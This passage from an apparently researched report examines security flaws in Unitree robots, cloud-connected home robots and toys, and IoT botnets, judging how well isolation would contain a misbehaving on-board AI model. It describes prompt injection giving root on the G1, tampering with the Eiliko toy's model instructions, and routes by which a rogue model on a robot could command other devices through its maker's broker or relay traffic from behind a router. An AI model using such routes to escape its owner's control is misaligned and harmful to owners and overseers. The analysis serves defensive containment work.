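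Mayoral-Vilches recorded messages inside the robot for ten minutes on 9 September 2025, just before the robot encrypted them. Each was about 4.5 to 4.6 KB. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, readings from every joint, a list of the programs on board, and processor and memory use. They contained no sound, images or maps. The full report's conclusion lists only this kind of data, and the body of *Cybersecurity AI* acknowledges that the inspection "didn't allow us to confirm" the wider surveillance the paper describes.

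The two papers show that the G1 can capture sound and video and has the means to send them, but neither shows a recording leaving the robot. One program monitors the microphones continuously, the camera and laser scanner publish to the internal message bus, and the robot includes Amazon software for streaming video to the cloud. The robot has no indicator to show people nearby when it is recording.

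The reported volume of traffic ought to help settle the question, since video takes up far more room than battery readings. A 4.6 KB message every 300 seconds works out at

4,600 bytes × 8 ÷ 300 seconds ≈ 123 bits per second,

or about 0.12 kbit/s. Both papers, however, give the rate to the main server as 1.03 Mbit/s, more than 8,000 times as much. A steady 1.03 Mbit/s would be enough for low-quality video. The short paper does not explain the gap. The full report provides another figure that makes it possible to check, the total number of bytes sent during the ten minutes.

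| Basis for the figure | Average rate |
|---|---|
| One 4.6 KB message every 300 seconds | 0.12 kbit/s |
| 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes | 2.5 kbit/s |
| 27,301 bytes to the second server in ten minutes | 0.36 kbit/s |
| Rate reported for the main server | 1,030 kbit/s |
| Rate reported for the second server | 390 kbit/s |

The totals and the reported rates cannot both describe the full ten minutes. At a steady 1.03 Mbit/s, the robot would have sent the main server about 77 MB, some 400 times what Mayoral-Vilches counted. He calls the figures "delivery rates", which may explain the gap, because Linux, the G1's operating system, uses that name for its estimate of how fast a connection moved its most recent data. A connection that sends a short burst and then sits idle for minutes can have a high delivery rate. If the figures came from that estimate, the 1.03 Mbit/s describes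 bursts lasting a small fraction of a second, and the byte totals better indicate how much data left the robot.

Those totals make continuous audio or video on these two connections very unlikely during that session. Ten minutes of speech compressed to 16 kbit/s would take up 1.2 MB, over six times what went to the main server, and video would need much more. A short clip or a few small pictures would have fitted. The known messages account for only part of the traffic, since two or three of them in ten minutes come to at most 14 KB out of 187 KB. Encryption, connection upkeep and other routine messages may make up the rest, but the report gives no breakdown.

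These totals do not cover every route by which data can leave the robot. The G1's chat program has its own connection to a different server, and the three researchers note that it could carry transcripts of conversations. A ten-minute sample from one robot also can't show what Unitree might request on another day, and the update service keeps a connection open through which the company can send commands.

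Unitree's account is closer to the captured messages than to the abstracts. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said its robots are offline by default, but that once a customer connects one, it may send basic information such as its serial number and health status. "Health status" fairly describes battery and joint temperatures, but perhaps not a list of every program on the robot. Mayoral-Vilches places the servers in China, while Unitree says they are in Singapore or the customer's own country. The robot's settings name one server for China and another for everywhere else, which is consistent with Unitree's statement but doesn't establish where either server is.

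Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and both papers conclude that humanoids need defensive AI of the kind that Alias develops. The full report calls the G1 a "trojan horse", which goes well beyond its data. Yet the same report calls the G1's security probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot, and it credits the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets a few pages after describing an encryption key that is identical on every G1. The measurements are still worth using, and Unitree more or less confirmed their main finding, but the captured messages and byte counts are more reliable than the papers' summaries.

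Owners have little control over these messages from inside the robot. The connections open within about five seconds of start-up, the robot restarts the telemetry programs if someone stops them, and encryption keeps owners from editing the settings. Mayoral-Vilches found no way to opt out. He recommends putting the robot on a separate network and blocking the connections at the router, which would work as long as the robot has no mobile connection of its own. But the update service depends on the same servers, so the block would probably also stop security fixes, including any for the Bluetooth flaw.

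### Outsiders in the maker's cloud

A robot's standing link to its maker is also useful to anyone who gets into the maker's systems. In their December 2025 conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, without being near it or on its local network. Disconnecting the robot from the internet would have protected it, as with the Go1's tunnel.

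The same researchers also gained root access through the robot's AI. They used prompt injection, which means giving a language model text or speech that it follows as if its owner had issued the instruction. On these robots, a person who could manipulate the conversational model could also control the operating system. A router could not have supplied the missing barrier between the two, because both were inside the robot.

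### The Go2's internal bus and its phone app

Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher bought a Go2 in October 2025 and found a serious flaw two days after it arrived. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that the robot's message bus accepted instructions from other machines on the local network without authenticating them, and that some of those instructions could make the robot run a program with root access. Unitree asked them to try a newer firmware version. The attack failed because that version no longer exposed the relevant part of the bus, but within the day they found a second way to reach the same vulnerable software.

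The second flaw concerned simple programs that owners build in the phone app to make the dog perform a series of actions. The robot did not check what the app sent, so a person who altered a program stored on the phone could run other code on the dog. Owners can also share programs through a marketplace in the app. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) warns that a malicious program from the marketplace could run code on the robot of any owner who imported it.

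Neither flaw required the robot to have internet access. To exploit the first, an attacker had to be on the robot's local network, so network segmentation would have helped. The second is harder to block by isolating the robot, because the phone is the one device that almost every isolation plan allows to contact it. The phone can download a program over its own connection and pass it to a robot that has never been online.

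Unitree responded much better than it had a few months earlier. Its security staff replied to Laflamme within a day, reproduced both flaws in November, and opened a formal channel for reporting security flaws on 19 November. Laflamme described them as prompt and respectful, though short of staff. However, a private link to his draft report, which he had given only to Unitree, turned up on social media. On 24 February 2026, shortly before he published, the company sent out a firmware update and introduced stricter checks on marketplace programs.

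Laflamme reports that Unitree will probably leave the first flaw open on the EDU version of the Go2, which it sells for research and teaching, because of "the nature and requirements of that offering". Presumably researchers buy that version so that they can send their own commands over the bus. Leaving the flaw open is a problem for containment, because an experimental model is more likely to run on a research robot than on a household one.

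In the same month, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) described a fixed key in the software that Unitree uses to package its firmware. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's "past hostility" to people who report flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products, but that nobody had published a way to install an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge. The flaw weakened one layer of the update system, but the public record does not show that it was enough by itself to compromise a robot.

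### The G1 in August 2026

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU and disclosed two more flaws on 27 August 2026. Each gave an outsider root access to the computer that controls the robot's movements.

Exploiting one flaw required access to the robot's local network. The robot's chat service did not properly check the files it accepted, and other programs on the robot obeyed commands without authentication. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. As in the December talk, weak separation inside the robot made the damage worse, letting a mistake in the chat service expose the computer that moves the legs.

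The other flaw began with Bluetooth. By then the G1 EDU no longer relied on a single built-in key for this link, and changing a robot's Wi-Fi settings required a key specific to that robot. Unitree's cloud supplied the key to the phone app. The cloud checked that the person asking had a Unitree account, which is free, but not that the account owned the robot, which was a failure of authorisation rather than authentication. A separate memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software allowed someone with access to the Wi-Fi settings to gain root access.

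Disconnecting the robot from the internet would not have prevented this attack. The attacker had to contact Unitree's cloud server, but the robot itself only needed to have its Bluetooth radio on.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July. According to Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, this was about two months after Laflamme's report, and the company also paid him $5,000. Because the check is on Unitree's server, it took effect for every robot at once, including those that never go online. However, the attack could still work for someone who already had a robot's key or whose account was linked to the robot (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

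Laflamme pointed out that an intruder with root access could spy through the robot, replace its AI models or disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg). An owner who relies on the robot's own software to limit what its model does would lose that protection once an intruder had root access.

### Can an infection spread from robot to robot?

Makris and Finisterre called the 2025 Bluetooth flaw "wormable": an infected robot could search for others in range and infect them, building a botnet (a group of compromised machines under one person's control) without further human effort. Their reasoning was sound, since all the robots accepted the same keys and each carried the radio needed to attack the next. But their published demonstration only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum reported the spread as the researchers' claim.

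Laflamme tested spread between robots directly in 2026, using two G1s in one room, and the compromised robot was able to attack the other. According to The Hacker News, the July ownership check prevents the attack as demonstrated. The other main public evidence of spread is the demonstrations in Shanghai that Recorded Future described.

A test with two robots can show only the first step of an outbreak. An infection keeps growing if each infected robot infects, on average, more than one other, and that depends on how close together people keep them. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* gives the range of the 2025 attack as roughly 30 metres. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, few enough across the world's homes and laboratories that most of them probably have no other Unitree robot within that range. An infection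 could spread more easily in a warehouse, at a trade fair or in a robotics department with a dozen machines, and a robot that travels between such places could carry it from one to another.

The change in key design affects how well isolation would work. When every robot shared one set of keys, an infected robot could attack its neighbours without internet access, so cutting off the whole building's internet would not have slowed the spread. The 2026 attack needed a separate key for each target from Unitree's cloud, so the company could stop the spread by refusing requests for keys, as it did from July. However, separate keys also made every robot's Bluetooth security depend on the company's server.

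The flaws in the robots themselves take longer to repair. When Laflamme published, The Hacker News could find no firmware version that Unitree had confirmed as a fix for either G1 flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists every version up to 1.5.2 as affected by the Bluetooth flaw. Humanoid.guide relays a September 2026 report that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch for the older UniPwn flaw. This secondhand report is hard to reconcile with the separate keys that Laflamme found on the G1 EDU, so Unitree may have repaired some models and not others.

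A firmware fix also has to be installed on each robot. Owners who keep a robot offline because they distrust its maker will be the last to receive the fix. Unless they install it by hand or turn off Bluetooth, their robots will remain vulnerable to anyone nearby.

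## Home robots exposed through the maker's cloud: DJI Romo, Shark and Energize Lab

An intruder has to be near a Unitree G1 to attack it over Bluetooth, but in 2026 researchers found several home robots that a stranger could watch or control from another country, because the maker's server gave one customer access to other customers' machines. *Vacuums in the Cloud* (Ullrich, Classen et al., 2019), a study of Neato and Vorwerk robot vacuums, had already called such machines a prime target because they carry sensors into private rooms, sit inside the home network and send the data they collect to the cloud.

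### How one broker serves a whole fleet

A maker with thousands of robots usually connects them all to one message broker, or to a group of servers that acts as one. Each robot has its own topics for status reports and commands, which its owner's phone app also uses. All these messages pass through the broker, so the maker usually controls there who may communicate with which robot.

Suppose a maker has sold one robot to Ana and another to Ben. When Ana's phone connects, it presents a token, a piece of data that proves the phone belongs to Ana's account. The broker authenticates the phone by checking that the token is genuine. If the phone then asks to subscribe to the camera topic of Ben's robot, the broker should look up who owns that robot and refuse. This second check is called authorisation, and the broker has to make it for every topic that a client wants to read or write.

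| Account | Robot 1 (Ana's) | Robot 2 (Ben's) | Robot 3 (Chloe's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Chloe | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

The rule behind the table is

allow(account, robot) = genuine(account) AND owns(account, robot).

If the maker leaves out the second half, all nine cells become "allow". The broker still authenticates everybody correctly, so people without an account can't connect and the server's records list only genuine customers. The connections are still encrypted. But Ana can now watch Ben's living room, and if the broker also fails to check what she publishes, she can drive his robot.

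The damage grows quickly with the size of the fleet. If *n* owners have one robot each, the correct rule permits *n* pairings of account and robot, but the faulty one permits *n*². For 7,000 robots, that is 49 million pairings instead of 7,000. Finding the other robots may take no effort, because brokers commonly let a client subscribe to many topics with a single request. This is useful for the maker's support staff, but customer accounts should not be able to do it.

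### DJI Romo

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The vacuum was a Romo, made by the Chinese drone maker DJI. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the DJI app communicated with the company's servers, then built his own app, which logged in with his robot's token. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's broker did not restrict which topics a logged-in client could read, and about 7,000 Romos in 24 countries began responding to Azdoufal as if he were their operator.

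His program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes, including the robots' serial numbers, cleaning routes, battery levels and obstacles encountered. He could also turn on cameras and microphones, and PC Gamer adds that each robot's internet address revealed its household's approximate location. TechSpot's higher total of more than 10,000 devices probably includes DJI's portable battery stations, which used the same servers and also showed up in his app.

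To protect privacy, DJI designed the Romo to store its room maps on the robot rather than in the cloud. Azdoufal could still reconstruct a home's floor plan from the position data that the robot sent out.

Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Azdoufal told The Verge, a technology news site, about the flaw, and The Verge contacted DJI. DJI said it had discovered the problem itself in late January, and it released automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw, but Azdoufal then showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data, including the journalist's own review unit. DJI had not yet applied the first patch to all its servers.

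The company also said it had always encrypted the connections. DroneXL accepts this but considers it irrelevant. Encryption protects messages from interception in transit, but here the broker delivered them in readable form to the wrong customer. The server identified Azdoufal correctly but failed to limit what he could do. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nevertheless called the problem an authentication flaw.

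The two patches left other flaws open. One let owners see their own robot's camera feed without entering the security PIN. The Verge agreed not to describe another, more serious flaw while DJI worked on it. As of 17 February, DJI was promising a fix within weeks.

Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit such flaws. Azdoufal is a software engineer who heads AI at a property management company, so his case is only modest evidence for this claim. The case does show that someone with no plan to test DJI's security could come across the flaw while working on a hobby.

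### Shark

SharkNinja's Shark robot vacuums had a similar flaw, but the excessive permission belonged to the robot rather than the customer's account. A researcher known as tokay0 took one apart and extracted its certificate, the digital credential it uses to identify itself to the message broker at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that this certificate allowed its holder to publish and subscribe to the topics of any Shark device in the same AWS Region, a geographical cluster of data centres. A security tester quoted by Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, called it "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

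The certificate gave more control than Azdoufal had over the Romos. According to Tom's Hardware, an intruder could use it to run commands with root access on other vacuums. On models with the necessary hardware, the intruder could also see the live camera feed and the stored map of the home, and read the Wi-Fi password, which the robot kept unencrypted. Somebody within range of the house could then use that password to join its network and try to reach the laptops on it, even after the owner had thrown the vacuum away.

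tokay0 tested this on two vacuums that he had bought. He also observed one AWS Region for 24 hours, in which he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers. About 674,000 of them, or 45%, gave a reply linked to the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) stresses that nobody had taken over 674,000 vacuums, only that they were visible on the network. tokay0 demonstrated control of one machine besides the one that supplied the certificate. It is still reasonable to suppose that a great many others were exposed, because the permission that failed was on the server and covered the whole region. How many models would have obeyed every command is less certain.

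SharkNinja took 141 days to repair the flaw. tokay0 reported it on 1 March, and SharkNinja acknowledged the report that month, according to CyberInsider (2026). He waited longer than the customary 90 days, then published on 13 July while the flaw was still open. SharkNinja repaired it a week later, on 20 July, and says it "completely addressed" the problem. There is no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Publishing before the repair put owners at extra risk for a week, but SharkNinja had known about the flaw for four months without repairing it.

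A missing contact address did not cause the delay. *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (Higginbotham, 2026), a survey for Consumer Reports, found that 84% of 80 smart-home manufacturers give security researchers an easy way to reach them. That makes it easier to deliver a report, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on it.

### Energize Lab

Azdoufal next found that he could read 13 million conversations from Eiliko, a small talking robot that Energize Lab sells as a companion for children and adults. They came from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, an average of about 190 for each. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises the investigation, which The Verge published in October 2026.

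The service had also analysed the conversations to build profiles of its users, including their names, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 of the profiles were of children. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as kind and hard-working. It also recorded that she felt isolated and had trouble trusting her family, which a swindler could exploit.

To check the claim, a reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko in August and talked with it for ten minutes the next day. When the reporter asked if it ever passed anything on, the toy replied that it would keep the reporter's secrets. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

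Azdoufal could also change what the robot said by altering its stored memory and its language model's instructions. After he did so, it got the reporter's name wrong, invented a car crash that had killed both parents, and argued for a flat Earth. Some of the model's safeguards held, so it still warned against getting into a stranger's car and avoided the question of whether vaccines cause autism. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change the whole fleet this way at once. He demonstrated the change on only one toy, and testing the rest would have meant tampering with toys that belonged to other people's children.

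The Energize Lab flaw let outsiders control Eiliko's AI, whereas the Romo and Shark flaws let them control a machine's camera and wheels. Eiliko's conversation depends on data held on a server, so an outsider who could edit that data could change the conversation without changing the software on the toy.

Energize Lab kept photographs of children and short audio recordings at web addresses that anyone could open without logging in. Earlier in the year, staff of two US senators had found a similar lapse in another toy robot, the Miko 3. The senators' letter to the manufacturer, published by Senator Blackburn's office, reports that the toy's responses in thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of conversations with children were open to the public. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) says that the database became inaccessible after Miko learned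 of the problem.

Energize Lab's response was much worse. It would not answer questions about the exposure. MPAK (2026) wrote on 18 October, in *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the company had not reacted at all for more than a month.

### Yarbo's yard robots, and the strangers in Ecovacs vacuums

A flaw of this kind is more dangerous in a heavier machine. Yarbo makes robots that mow lawns and clear snow. Andreas Makris, who had helped to uncover the Go1's hidden tunnel, published his findings about them in May 2026. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) describes how every robot had the same root password, Yarbo had left remote-access tunnels open, and the broker was so weakly protected that anyone with access to one robot could access them all. Fox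 News puts the number of affected robots at roughly 6,000. An intruder could watch through a robot's cameras and obtain its location and its owner's email address and Wi-Fi password.

Makris, who was in Germany, demonstrated the danger by steering a 200-pound (91 kg) mower outside a family home in upstate New York. TechRadar reports that Sean Hollister of The Verge lay down in its path. Yarbo acknowledged that the main technical findings were accurate and said it had begun sending out fixes. Its task was harder than that of SharkNinja, which could protect its whole fleet at once with better rules at the broker. Yarbo's shared password was on the robots themselves, so each of them presumably needs new software.

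In all these cases the known intruders were researchers. The main example of strangers misusing such access involves vacuums made by Ecovacs, a Chinese company. In October 2024 Australia's ABC News reported that people had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities that May, driven them around and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords leaked from other websites. If so, even perfect ownership rules on the broker would not have stopped them, because they logged in as the owners. The remedy is stronger authentication, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

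Ecovacs also had a weakness in its phone app. *ECOVACS HOME mobile app plugins do not properly validate TLS certificates* (2025), an entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that parts of the app did not properly check that they were connected to the company's real server. Anyone who could intercept the connection could have obtained the tokens that keep an owner logged in. CISA lists version 3.0.0 of the app as unaffected. It recorded only a proof of concept for this flaw, so there is no sign that the people who shouted at families had used it.

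### Counting robot flaws

A few well-reported cases can't show how common such flaws are. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis of the database, using data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
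|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 assessed | 0.7% |
| Robot-specific flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific flaw with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific flaw that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

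The figures are good evidence that most published robot flaws don't require an attacker to handle the machine. At least 40 of the robot-specific flaws need no login and have no confirmed fix, since 167 need no login and only 127 records are confirmed as fixed.

The 79% is a share of recorded flaws, not of robots open to attack. Each record stands for one flaw, so a flaw that affects hundreds of thousands of vacuums can count the same as one in a laboratory robot that only a few universities own. The selection is also uneven, because researchers examine machines that they can afford and take apart. Alias Robotics had earlier started its own list, which its paper *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes as contributed by the community. A list like that grows with the number of people looking for flaws as well as with the number of flaws.

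The lack of a confirmed fix also doesn't prove that a flaw remains, because a manufacturer can repair its server without telling anyone, and the record may then stay open. The database shows confirmed fixes for 90% of the flaws in AI software. Part of the gap may exist because much of that software is developed in public, where anyone can see a repair.

The group may not be fully independent. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions, lists VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the group's Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne calls the programme vendor-neutral, but it works in robot security and benefits if buyers worry about the risks. This is no reason to reject the counts, but judging physical safety involves more opinion than judging whether an attack needs a login.

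The first row is less useful for judging containment because it combines attacks over the internet, which an owner can block by taking the robot offline, with attacks over Bluetooth. Another 229 assessed records fall outside the first two rows. Many of these presumably require the attacker to have a program or an account on the machine already. That requirement is an obstacle for an outsider, but a model running on the robot would start with some of that access.

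### Why the barrier belongs on the server

Signed firmware would not have stopped the Romo or Shark intrusions. The robots were running their makers' genuine software, so they would have passed a signature check at every start-up, and the commands they executed arrived through the proper channel.

Repairing the server worked much better because SharkNinja's change protected every vacuum at once, including those whose owners never heard about the flaw. Unitree's ownership check later protected G1s against the key requests in the same way. Central control also has a drawback, since one wrong rule had exposed the whole fleet in the first place. "The server" may also be many machines, and DJI's first patch did not reach all of them. Customers could neither make the repair nor easily verify it. Until the maker acted, their surest precaution was to take the vacuum offline and lose its app features.

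The Shark case is the most relevant to a model that acts against its owner's wishes. tokay0 had to take a vacuum apart to get its certificate, but a program with root access to the vacuum would already have had it. Such a program could have sent commands to other people's vacuums through SharkNinja's own broker. An allow-list that let the vacuum contact only that broker would not have prevented this, because every message would have gone to the permitted address. The main remaining limit was the AWS Region, since Amazon keeps its regions separate, but that one region held at least 1.5 million devices.

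Nobody has reported a model doing this, and a vacuum's computer is poorly suited to running a capable one. The same design in a humanoid would be more worrying. The remedy is for the broker to accept messages sent with a robot's credential only on that robot's own topics, as the DART system did for its tabletop robots. This limit is containment in the strict sense because it holds whatever the robot's software sends.

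The maker can still send commands to every robot in the fleet. If each robot checked that its commands were signed by its owner's phone, someone who controlled only the broker could not steer it. But the maker would write the software that does this checking, and could remove the check with an over-the-air update.

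## Botnets of cameras, routers and TV boxes, from Mirai to Kimwolf

Apart from the Ecovacs intrusions, there is little sign that criminals have used the known robot flaws, but they have taken over millions of cameras, routers and TV boxes. The resulting botnets are the best available evidence of what people do with large numbers of hijacked devices, and of how well a home router protects the devices behind it.

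### Mirai and the factory passwords

In September 2016 a botnet called Mirai sent more than 600 gigabits of traffic a second to Krebs on Security, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. Such a flood, called a distributed denial-of-service attack, is meant to overwhelm a site so that ordinary visitors can't get through. A month later Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, the attack nearly stopped the internet for many people on the US East Coast.

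Mirai mainly infected video recorders, security cameras, routers and printers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of the outbreak. It traces the infections to devices that accepted logins from the internet and still had the standard usernames and passwords set by their manufacturers. Mirai's software contained 62 of these username and password pairs. The botnet infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at 200,000 to 300,000, and later peaked at about 600,000.

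Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the password stayed the same, so the device could soon be infected again. Checking the firmware's signature at start-up would probably have made little difference, since Mirai did not need to alter the firmware. A router that refused incoming connections would have protected a camera behind it, but many of the infected devices were routers.

Mirai's source code appeared on a hackers' forum on 30 September 2016. After that, no single police operation could have ended Mirai, because rival operators built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate clusters of control servers and more than 15,000 attacks. One version caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in November, and police arrested a suspect the following February. By then the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices.

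### BadBox 2.0 and devices compromised before sale

The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity*, a public warning from June 2025, explains that criminals either installed malicious software on BadBox 2.0 devices before they were sold or hid it in apps that the devices required during set-up. A strong password would not have protected the owners against either method. The devices included TV streaming boxes, digital projectors, picture frames and car entertainment systems, most of them made in China.

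Google sued the operators of the BadBox 2.0 botnet in a New York federal court in July 2025. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts its size at over 10 million devices. These ran the open-source version of Android, without Google's certification or security features, and the operators used them for large-scale advertising fraud. Google also updated Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, to block apps associated with BadBox. That presumably did little for the infected devices, since the FBI lists a missing Play Protect certificate, or an instruction to switch Play Protect off, among the warning signs.

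Criminals also used the devices as residential proxies, which relay a customer's traffic through someone else's home connection so that websites see the household's IP address instead of the customer's. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the devices' owners could get into trouble with the authorities for what strangers had done.

The legal action did not end the business. In July 2026, Google and the FBI disrupted NetNut, a relay service with more than 2 million Android devices. Malware including BadBox 2.0 had infected them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google, FBI Disrupt NetNut Residential Proxy Network Powered by Millions of Devices*.

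Public statements about BadBox 2.0 do not identify who in the supply chain installed the software. In a later case, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, deliberately built a backdoor into its own products and sold access to criminals. The backdoor affected more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google requires Android manufacturers to pass security tests, but Videostrong found a way to load the malicious software just after a customer first switched the box on, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Google says it has closed that gap.

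Since the manufacturer also signs the firmware, the owner can only protect the device through the network. An allow-list could in principle have stopped a TV box from relaying strangers' traffic, but few households could write one for a device that fetches video from many places.

### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the devices behind the router

Aisuru began as a botnet for flooding targets with traffic. In October 2025 one of its attacks reached nearly 30 terabits a second, close to 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's site. Later that month Krebs on Security reported that its operators had turned to renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as relays, which brought steadier income and less attention.

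Kimwolf spread through relay software that many cheap TV boxes already carried. The software let paying customers send their internet traffic through the box. The relay services should have kept those customers out of the rest of the household's network, but a widespread flaw let them in. Kimwolf's operators used the flaw to infect other Android devices in the same homes, and by January 2026 the botnet had spread to more than 2 million devices. Krebs on Security also reported that it was surprisingly common in company and government networks.

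Home routers did not stop this because the TV box had opened the connection from inside the home network, as a robot does when it contacts its maker's message broker. Anyone who could misuse the box could then reach devices that were not directly reachable from the internet, such as digital photo frames and webcams.

Kimwolf is therefore more relevant than Mirai to the case of a model that acts against its owner's wishes. A model embedded in a household device is already behind the router, as the TV box was, and shares a network with other devices that may not be well protected. Network segmentation could have kept the TV box from reaching the photo frame, but it would not have stopped the box from relaying traffic to the internet.

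Synthient, a start-up that tracks relay services, published its findings on Kimwolf in January 2026, and dozens of the services repaired the flaw, which helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces. On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes the seizure of internet domains and virtual servers that the operators used to control the devices.

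In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that he faced charges in Canada and the United States, including a US count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

As of early November 2026, what was left of Kimwolf was far easier for network operators to handle, but other botnets were still selling access to people's home networks. The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reports researchers' estimate that one of these, GreedyRat, had more than 100,000 devices active each day.

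Seizing a control server cuts the operators off from the devices but doesn't repair them. Some botnets have no central server to seize. Hajime, for example, which appeared around the same time as Mirai, passed its software updates through a public file-sharing network. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) found that it had never attacked anyone, and mentions speculation that a well-meaning hacker was behind it.

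### How researchers count a botnet

Researchers usually cannot inspect the infected devices, so they count traces that the devices leave on the internet. Mirai looked for new victims by contacting addresses at random, so Antonakakis and colleagues monitored a block of 4.7 million addresses for its probes. The block contained about one in every 900 addresses in IPv4, the older and more widely used version of the internet's address system.

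They could recognise a probe because one number in it, which is normally random, always matched the address it was going to. That number has 32 bits, so an ordinary packet has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching by accident. Among the 370 billion packets they recorded, they would have expected

370 billion ÷ 2³² ≈ 86 accidental matches.

They found 116.2 billion, so there was practically no chance of confusing Mirai with other traffic.

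The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the botnet's peak size, mainly because internet providers keep giving their customers new addresses. Herwig and colleagues cite research showing that German providers tend to do this every 24 hours. A single camera infected for seven months on such a connection would show up as roughly 210 addresses. To avoid this overcounting, Antonakakis and colleagues counted only machines that were actively probing at the start of each hour.

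Counting addresses can also undercount infected devices. All the devices in a home usually share one public address, so an infected TV box, camera and photo frame may look like one machine.

Researchers could count devices infected with Hajime by a different method, because each one generated an encryption key that they could record. The key stayed the same when the device's address changed, but a device that was infected again after a restart generated a new one. Because the median infection lasted only about five hours, the number of keys was also far higher than the number of devices.

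| Botnet | Published figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 55.4 million | Addresses that sent probes over seven months |
| Mirai | About 600,000 | Highest number of devices active at one time |
| Hajime | 10.5 million | Different keys recorded |
| Hajime | About 95,000 | Highest number of devices active at one time |
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million | Compromised devices, according to Google |
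| Kimwolf | Over 2 million | Infected devices, according to researchers |
| Kimwolf | Over 1 million | Infected devices, according to US prosecutors |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | Over 3 million | Infected devices as of March 2026, according to US prosecutors |

The prosecutors' lower figure for Kimwolf, "over a million", comes from a May 2026 statement reprinted by Alaska Native News. It is consistent with "over 2 million", and prosecutors may have chosen a number they could defend in court.

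These figures can't reliably be added together, because the same TV box may appear in several totals. Google describes the relay business as dependent on overlapping botnets whose operators constantly resell access. The figures show that criminals controlled millions of devices, but they are too uncertain to establish how many million.

### What the botnets did, and whether any ran a large AI model

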